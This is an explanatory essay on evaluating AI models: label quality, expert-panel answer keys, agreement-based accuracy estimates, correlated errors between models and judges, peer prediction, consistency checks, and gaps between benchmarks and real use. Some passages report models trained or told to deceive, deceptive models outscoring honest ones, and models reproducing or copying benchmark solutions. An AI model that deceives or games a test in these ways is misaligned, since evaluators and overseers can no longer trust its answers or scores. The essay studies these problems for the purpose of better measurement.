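Most people who test an AI model would ask experts for the answer key rather than use their own opinions. The position paper *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* traces the term "ground truth" to remote sensing, which has used it since the 1960s. There it could mean measurements made on the ground, as opposed to interpretations of data collected from a distance. The term often has a looser meaning in AI. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, explain that it refers to the data developers treat as correct when they train a system and measure its accuracy. In one of their examples, each job candidate in the data is labeled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". This is a proxy label, because nobody can check it the way one checks an eclipse prediction.

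*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an 11-month field study of managers at a major US hospital who were trying out five machine-learning tools. All five had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in practice. When the managers looked for an explanation, they began to see how uncertain the knowledge behind the labels was. The paper describes a gap between the experts' "know-what", which the labels capture, and the know-how that experts use in their work.

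The study covered only five tools in one hospital, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is. Tools can also perform worse than expected for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as differences between a hospital's patients and those in the developer's data. But the managers could not have discovered the problem from the accuracy figures, because those figures were calculated by assuming the labels were correct.

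How much does a score against expert labels tell us about accuracy? Wherever the tool and the experts give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. Their success rates can therefore differ by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree:

|tool's accuracy − experts' accuracy| ≤ 1 − score

Suppose a tool matches the experts' labels on 95% of scans, and 90% of the labels are correct. Then the tool is right on between 85% and 95% of the scans. It also repeats at least half of the experts' mistakes. Out of every 100 labels, only 90 are correct, so a tool that matches 95 must match at least 5 of the 10 wrong ones.

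A high score against experts therefore shows that a tool is about as good as the experts, but someone still has to measure how accurate the experts are. Sometimes this is possible. If the labels are radiologists' opinions about whether a lump is cancer, a hospital could take a few hundred cases in which a surgeon later removed the lump and a laboratory examined it, then score both the radiologists and the tool against the laboratory results. This is slow and expensive, and the cases that went to surgery may not be typical. Many other questions have no equivalent test.

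### A panel of economists as the key

Economics has many questions of this kind. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) scored 15 language models against the panels of leading academic economists run by the Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago. The panellists rate their agreement with propositions on topics such as trade, taxes and banking, choosing one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Gürdal and Torul gave the models 885 of these propositions, dating from 2011 to 2026, and counted the panellists' most common answer as correct.

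The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched this answer on 64.63% of the propositions, and the worst, Grok 4.1, on 45.20%. The economists themselves matched it 52.4% of the time. The best model's higher score does not necessarily mean that it is a better economist than the typical member of the panel.

An economist matches the key whenever she votes with the largest group, so the 52.4% is roughly the average size of that group, not a measure of accuracy. It would rise to 100% if the economists all agreed, whether or not they were right. A program could also score 100% by predicting the most popular vote, without any knowledge of economics. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge this limitation, noting that where only 40% of the panel chose "agree", for example, their method treats agreement with the most common view as correctness.

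Suppose the most popular answer is correct 70% of the time. A model that matches it on 65% of the propositions could then be right on anywhere from 35% of them, if it repeated all the panel's mistakes, to 95%, if it corrected them all.

Models often lose marks for giving the same verdict as the panel less emphatically. The economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1% of their responses, while the models chose it in about 0.1%. If answers one step away also count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matches the panel on 96.61% of the propositions, but that standard may be too generous because it counts "uncertain" as a match for "agree".

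The models' answers were also further from the key where the economists' votes were more spread out. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models do badly on contested questions, but the key is also least reliable on those questions, since the most popular answer may have only slightly more support than the next one. The larger gap could come from worse answers, a less reliable key, or both, and their scores can't show which.

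The panel's votes are also public, so a model may simply have read them. Gürdal and Torul tested two models for this. Gemini 1.5 Pro had noticeably larger errors on propositions published just after its training data ended, while Claude 3 Haiku showed no clear change.

The scores are still useful to someone who wants to know what leading economists are likely to think. A journalist looking for the mainstream view of a tariff could reasonably prefer a model that often matches the panel, but a finance minister who wants to know what the tariff will do needs evidence that the panel is right.

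### Errors in the key

Scoring can go wrong even in mathematics, where questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's vote. Some of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, have turned out to contain errors. An error can be a wrong answer in the key or a badly worded problem, and either can make a model lose marks for good mathematics.

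Errors in such a key affect scores differently from errors in yes-or-no labels. If the answer is a large number, a model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key by chance. It would have to make the same mistake as the problem's author or have seen the key. So if 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score about 90%, and a model that scored 97% would look suspicious. These errors therefore matter most when people compare very good models, which score near the top of the scale.

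Mathematicians can correct their answer keys. Once someone suspects a mistake, others can check the proof or repeat the calculation without having to trust the author or the model, whereas reviewing an economist's vote only produces another vote. But if mathematicians recheck only the problems on which a model disagreed with the key, the corrections can only raise the model's score, so they should also recheck some of the problems on which the two agreed.

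The lawyer's file needs the same treatment. Suppose 120 of her 500 "correct" answers are really the senior partner's opinions, and the partner is right on 90% of such questions, so about 12 of the answers are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, each wrong answer reverses the model's mark, so the model's true total is somewhere between 448 and 472 instead of 460. That is between 90% and 94%, close enough to the recorded 92% that the errors hardly matter.

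But she is least likely to have found rulings for the 20 questions most like her clause. If all 20 are scored against the partner's opinions, and 2 of those opinions are wrong, the model's score of 12 could mean anything from 10 to 14 right answers. She scored 14. If she shared both wrong opinions and the model did not, the true scores are 12 for her and 14 for the model. This is quite possible if she learned contract law from the partner.

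## Can agreement or consistency replace an answer key?

Suppose the lawyer has another 500 yes-or-no questions, knows none of the answers, and has no senior partner to ask. She puts them to three AI models and counts how often each pair gives the same answer. If the models make their mistakes independently, she can work out how accurate each one is from the three agreement rates, even though two models can agree when both are wrong.

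### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Call the models A, B and C, and number them 1, 2 and 3 in the formulas. If A is right with probability p1 and B with probability p2, they agree at the rate

p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

The algebra is simpler if we measure everything from the level of a coin toss. Let b = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is always right. Let c = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1. The formula then becomes

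c12 = b1 × b2

The other two pairs give c13 = b1 × b3 and c23 = b2 × b3. Solving for b1,

b1 = √(c12 × c13 / c23)

If A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then b1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C, so the lawyer has scored all three without looking up any answers.

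Estimating models' accuracy from how often they agree on yes-or-no questions requires some assumptions. The models must do better than chance, because three models that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree at the same rates as three that were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Each model must also be equally accurate whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Otherwise, two models that said "yes" to everything would always agree and look perfect. Most importantly, the models' errors must be independent given the correct answer, so learning that model A got a question wrong must not make it any more likely that model B did too.

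The estimate is also noisier than an ordinary score. With 500 questions, the standard error for A is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the lawyer had the answers. With only the 20 questions most like her clause, the error would be too large for the estimate to be very useful.

Methods of this kind can work well. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of Dawid and Skene's 1979 method to nine small language models and 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice. The program starts with a guess about how reliable each model is and uses it to work out which answers are probably correct. It then re-estimates each model's reliability from those answers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Combining the models' answers using these reliabilities gave the right answer on 76.9% of held-out questions. Using reliabilities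 taken from an answer key gave 76.2%, a difference that could easily be chance, and giving every model equal weight gave 71.4%.

So agreement was about as good as an answer key for deciding which models to rely on, but much worse for deciding how confident to be. On average, the method gave its chosen answers a 99.1% probability of being correct, but fewer than 77% were. Rozza and colleagues also found that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent models would.

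### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

Now suppose A, B and C all give the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated textbook, and behave as before on the rest. Their agreement rates rise to about 79%, 73% and 70%. The formula gives:

| Model | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 91% |
| B | 64% | 85% |
| C | 56% | 78% |

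All three models are less accurate than before, but their estimates have gone up because the formula counts every shared mistake as evidence that the models are right.

The lawyer would have no way to notice, because the three agreement rates are just enough to calculate the three accuracies, with none left to test the assumptions. A fourth model provides a weak test. Suppose model D makes the same shared mistakes and is right on 60% of the other questions. She can estimate A's accuracy from each of the three trios that include A, and gets 91%, 90% and 88%. With 500 questions, she would probably attribute the differences to chance, but all three estimates are far above A's true accuracy of 72%.

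The formula can overestimate accuracy even when the models haven't learned from a common textbook. Suppose every model gets the easier half of the questions right, and on the other half each model is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each model is then 80% accurate overall. But any two agree on 76% of the questions, which gives an estimated accuracy of 86% under the formula. The estimate is too high because the models' errors all fall on the harder half of the questions.

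### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Accurate models often agree because they are often right, so the researchers counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong option. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among each question's three wrong options. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

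Some of the agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions. A good examiner writes wrong options that tempt people, and a tempting option could attract two models that have nothing in common. That doesn't help someone counting votes, because the wrong option still gets both votes.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more mistakes than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and, where they knew it, the underlying architecture.

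Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time. If they agreed 91% of the time instead, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.) The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

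More recent models show it too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models acting as judges, which read two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. They measured the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for judges that always err together. They then converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

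effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The errors of ten judges built from small open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) had a correlation (ρ) of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were much more accurate, at 91–93% on 400 pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this figure measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The three judges' majority was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone.

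Errors in the answer key could account for some of that correlation. Suppose each judge is right 96% of the time and the judges make independent mistakes, but 4% of the reference labels are wrong. All the judges that answer a mislabeled item correctly are marked wrong together. Each judge would then appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested for label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed ρ. But they report this for the ten open-weight judges, which were already wrong on more than a third of the items, so a few bad labels made little difference. The figure for the three frontier judges is less secure.

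Bad labels don't explain all the errors that models share, however. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that people rarely know. The models tended to guess too high or too low on the same questions, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of extreme cases. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

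Asking one model the same question repeatedly is even less like asking independent sources. Its answers vary, and taking the most common one removes some of the random variation. But as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. If the model answers "enforceable" 70% of the time, the majority of a hundred answers will almost certainly be "enforceable", whatever the law is.

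### What if several models concur?

Suppose the lawyer has not yet formed a view about the clause and thinks it as likely to be enforceable as not. She asks three models that are each right on 80% of such questions, and all three answer that it is enforceable. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98%

If the three always gave the same answer, the second and third would add nothing and the probability would be 80%.

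Real models fall somewhere in between. Say all three give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions and make independent mistakes on the rest, and each is right 80% of the time overall. When they are unanimous, they are right 86% of the time. Agreement from the other two models therefore raises her confidence by only 6 points, instead of the 18 it would add if all their mistakes were independent.

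When ten such models all agree, their answer would be right only 73% of the time, which is worse than a single model. They all give the same wrong answer on the tenth of questions where they share a mistake. On the rest, each model still errs on about one question in nine, so all ten are right together less than a third of the time. Complete agreement is therefore often a sign of a shared mistake. The exact figure depends on my made-up numbers, but a lawyer who keeps adding models until she feels sure could easily go wrong in this way.

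Average correlations between pairs of models can badly understate how often all the models are wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a frontier pool were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions (3.3%). That was far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, and the gap remained when the pool included only one model from each provider. Voting can't help on such questions because no model has the right answer.

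Low agreement between models can still be a useful warning. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used three models to infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were more accurate in the settings where they agreed more, with a correlation of 0.94. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) found an even closer match between agreement and accuracy when models read the direction of symbols on eye charts. But every symbol on one chart pointed right, and the models tended to answer "right" whatever the direction, so they could agree and be correct on that chart without reading it. In both studies, the researchers could tell that agreement tracked accuracy only because they had the correct answers.

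The way a question is asked can lead models to agree on a wrong answer. In *NepPlural* (2026), models labelled comments about migration from Nepal with personas such as "Pro-Migration". When they had to choose a persona for every comment, they agreed with one another but gave personas to many comments that human annotators thought expressed none. When they could decline to choose, they did about as well as a native speaker. If the lawyer asks every model "Which precedent makes this clause enforceable?", they may likewise agree on a precedent even if none makes it enforceable.

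She could do better by checking how often the models are right when they agree. Suppose that in her old file of 500 questions, all three models agreed on 400 and were right on 384 of those, or 96%, but that among the 20 questions most like her clause, they agreed on 12 and were right on only 7. Twelve cases are very few, but the result is reason enough not to apply the 96% to her clause. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes judges share. Agreement can make a short answer key more useful, but it can't replace the key, because the lawyer needs known answers to measure how reliable agreement is.

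### Peer prediction

Could one reward sources in a way that makes them answer honestly, even when nobody can check the answers? Economists have designed schemes for this, called peer prediction, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted one to language models. It involves several participants, whose answers need scoring, and an "expert", which can be a much weaker model. To score A's answer, the scheme does the following:

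1. The expert estimates how likely B's answer is before seeing A's.
2. The expert reads A's answer and estimates the likelihood of B's answer again.
3. A's score is log(new probability) − log(old probability).
4. The scheme repeats this for other participants and experts and averages the results.

For example, if A's answer raises the probability of B's answer from 20% to 40%, A scores log 2, or about 0.69. If A's answer lowers it from 20% to 10%, A scores −0.69. The scheme therefore rewards answers that help predict what others will say. This differs from rewarding agreement, because an answer can help predict a different one. For instance, someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistake others will make.

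Qiu and colleagues state a known theorem about the scheme. If all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how everyone's private answers are related, then honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher expected reward. Roughly, this is because distorting an answer can't add information about what others think and may remove some.

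"Honest" here means reporting the answer one has privately arrived at, even if it is false. If three models all learned the same mistaken rule about clauses like the lawyer's, their honest answers would predict one another well and earn high scores. The theorem also allows other strategies to score as well as honesty. If all participants swapped "yes" and "no", and the experts knew it, their answers would be just as informative about one another. The agreement formula also can't distinguish three models that are usually right from three that are wrong just as often.

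Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of shared beliefs is unrealistic, so they prove a second theorem without it. They assume instead that everyone's beliefs are drawn independently from the same population and that the differences between them are limited. With enough participants and experts, a participant is then very likely to gain at most a small amount, ε, by lying. The numbers required can be large. Suppose there are two possible answers and the two constants that measure how much beliefs vary add up to 1. For ε = 0.1 with 95% probability, their formula requires 626 participants and 626 experts. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

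The experiments used far fewer models and still had some success. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet the method worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge.

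Surprisingly, weak experts were often better at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. According to the paper, a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so A's answer has little effect on its predictions. A weak expert relies more on A's answer, so a misleading one harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

Most of these deceptive models were ordinary models that the researchers had told to deceive. The lawyer instead needs to find out whether an honest answer is right. For individual answers, the best correlation between score and correctness was 0.19, and with the largest expert it was negative. (Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, and an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached only 0.24.) When the scores were averaged by subject, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general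 knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

The scheme can also fail when honest participants are not a majority. In one experiment with four participants, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. A weaker expert did better in a similar experiment, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The theorems don't cover participants who coordinate their lies.

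### Consistency checks

The lawyer can test a single model by checking whether its answers are consistent with each other. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 that the clause is enforceable and, when she asks separately, 0.4 that it is not. The two should add up to 1, so she can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing any contract law.

Someone who bet according to both figures would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the clause is enforceable and 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they would spend $1.10 to get back a dollar and lose 10 cents either way.

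But the check doesn't show which figure is wrong. Perhaps the 0.7 is right and the 0.4 should be 0.3, or the 0.4 is right and the 0.7 should be 0.6. Both might be far off. The inconsistency is a reason to trust the model less on this question, but not to move towards either answer.

Passing the check shows even less. A model that gives 0.7 and 0.3 is consistent, but so is one that gives 0.1 and 0.9, and they can't both be right about the clause. A model that gives 0.5 to every question always passes, even though its answers are useless.

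Still, if better forecasters tend to be more consistent, consistency could be evidence of skill. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on questions about future events, using models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview that are now well out of date. They devised ten checks. One requires that rewording a question leaves its probability unchanged. Another uses conditional probabilities:

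P(A) × P(B, if A happens) = P(A and B)

For example, if a model gives a 50% chance that the case reaches the court of appeal and a 60% chance that the clause is upheld if it does, it should give a 30% chance that both happen.

The researchers measured violations by how much money a trader could be sure of making from the model's probabilities. They compared this with Brier scores, which they could calculate because the outcomes were known by then. On both question sets, forecasters that violated the conditional check less tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The simpler check on a claim and its negation tracked Brier scores much less well. Its correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

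So the lawyer couldn't pick any check and treat the result as a score. Paleka and colleagues tested only a small group of forecasters, and they note that better models may be better at both tasks. Even o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check more than half the time, at least as badly as a forecaster who assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation.

They also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its probabilities to make them consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The lawyer's example shows why. Changing 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.65 and 0.35 makes them add up to 1, but if the model has misread the leading case, it will still favour the wrong answer.

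## Does a benchmark score still count when real use differs from the benchmark?

The lawyer's file came from her own work, so it shows how well the model does when she uses it. Most people have no such file and rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Suppose her colleague has never used the model but reads that it scored 90% on a benchmark of yes-or-no legal questions. He wants to ask it whether a client can end a lease early. How well does the 90% predict whether the answer he gets will be right?

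His use could differ from the benchmark in several ways:

- The benchmark may consist mostly of routine questions, while he brings mostly hard ones.
- A test question comes with all the facts that matter. He may leave out a letter from the landlord because he doesn't realise it changes the answer.
- The testers record the model's answer directly, but he has to read a long reply, ask follow-up questions and decide what it all amounts to.
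- The benchmark gives a mark for the right "yes" or "no", while he needs advice that his client can act on.
- The testers may have connected the model to software, such as a case-law search, that he doesn't have.
- The model may have seen the test questions and their answers in training. It has not seen his lease.

Researchers have measured several of these gaps, mainly in medicine and programming.

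### Members of the public with a medical problem

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out. For each scenario, they agreed on the best course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

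Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Model alone: names a relevant condition | Model alone: picks the best action | Model mentions a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
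|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group picked the best action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Much of the drop in accuracy at identifying conditions happened before the models gave any advice. Researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Accuracy fell further because participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants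 listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random.

The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models' exam scores were a poor guide to these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, and their exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the participants using it scored under 20% on the matching scenario. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated,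 so the exam scores didn't predict which scenarios would go badly.

The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choice of action, real users scored only 2 or 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

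The study has important limits. The researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, and far better models have since replaced the three they tested. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions, though Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher exam scores will bring better results with real users. The participants were not ill or frightened. Listing more conditions also makes it easier to name at least one relevant one, so the drop from about 95% to a third may partly reflect participants' short lists. The drop in choosing the right action, from 56% to about 43%, is much smaller.

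The same score can therefore mean different things for different people. The colleague has spent years learning which facts matter in a lease, so when talking to the model he would probably get answers closer to its benchmark performance than his client would.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used programming benchmark of 500 tasks taken from problems that users reported in open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix (a patch). The patch counts as correct if it passes automated tests that the model hasn't seen.

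In a real project, maintainers read each patch and decide whether to merge it into the project's code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. All but 31 of the patches had passed the automated tests.

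Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, acceptance was 24 percentage points below the test score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it.

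These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of the tasks and had patches accepted on a little over 20%, or about a third after the adjustment. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would still be about 15 to 30 points.

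Maintainers rejected some working patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't measure. Other rejected patches broke something else or didn't solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. The distinction matters for the colleague, who might be willing to rewrite clumsy advice but needs it to be correct.

A higher score could also reflect real progress that users would hardly notice. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model's patches had failed the tests, the newer model's patches passed and were rejected only for code quality.

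Failing the tests was good evidence that a patch was unacceptable. Maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed, which covered 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those problems. Passing the tests was much weaker evidence that a patch was acceptable.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems with style. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. But it thinks the gap may help explain its earlier finding that open-source developers in early 2025 worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40–52% of the tasks in this benchmark.

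### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that required something the task description never mentioned. One task had tests that looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

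Since 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty, even if the engineers would have found nothing wrong with the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI had been confident that the share was between 5% and 10%, partly because maintainers had merged the original fixes. But a good original fix doesn't guarantee that its tests will be fair to other fixes. (METR's single wrongly rejected problem out of 27 is consistent with the audit, because a faulty test can reject a patch that was wrong anyway.)

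OpenAI also found evidence of test contamination, where models have seen test questions or answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which account for 6 percentage points on the benchmark. One task required a setting, "edit_only", that its description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced the setting.

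To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions during the questioning and could have revealed details, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

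How much does contamination inflate a score? Suppose a model has seen a share c of the questions and always gets those right. If its accuracy on unseen questions is a, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

a = (score − c) / (1 − c)

If the colleague's model had been trained on 30% of the legal benchmark's questions, its score of 90% would mean about 86% accuracy on new questions. If it had been trained on half, the figure would be 80%. He will rarely know this share, and the model may not have memorized every question it was trained on. But any contamination of this kind makes the published score higher than the model's accuracy on new questions.

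OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people use, so it helps that someone else had also checked. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one programmer's audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

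The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means the top model passed about 587 tasks, but the AI-assisted review found only 531 sound tasks and the engineers found 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. It might have benefited from lax tests, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' own change histories.

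### One model with two scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its task and controls what the model can remember from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments: 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter.

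In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none".

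An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar gap. It scored 7.8% in the standard harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI got 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits its own coverage did too. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but part of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

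According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's result for Sol by saying that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if developers report them and their cost. That rule is reasonable for comparing companies, but the colleague needs to know whether his own software works more like the standard harness or the adapter. If a legal research product discards the model's reasoning after each message, a score from a harness that keeps it could greatly overstate how well the model will perform for him.

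### Correcting for a different mix of questions

A difference in the mix of questions is the easiest to correct, because one can reweight the score:

accuracy in use = sum over question types of (share in use × accuracy on that type)

Suppose the developer publishes separate scores for routine and hard questions, and the colleague estimates how often he will ask each type:

| Question type | Share of benchmark | Share of his questions | Model's accuracy |
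|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 40% | 95% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Not in the benchmark | 0% | 20% | unknown |

The benchmark score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 90%. For his own mix, the two tested types contribute

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.66

The untested type can add 0 to 20 points, so the model's accuracy on his questions lies between 66% and 86%, which is below the published 90% even in the best case. The width of the range equals the share of untested questions, however large the benchmark is.

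He could narrow the range with further assumptions. If the untested questions are at least as difficult as the hard ones, the model should get no more than 70% of them right, so its overall accuracy is at most 80%. If it does no worse than a coin toss on them, its overall accuracy is at least 76%. But the second assumption could easily be wrong. If the untested questions concern a statute that changed last month, a model that keeps applying the old rule could get nearly all of them wrong.

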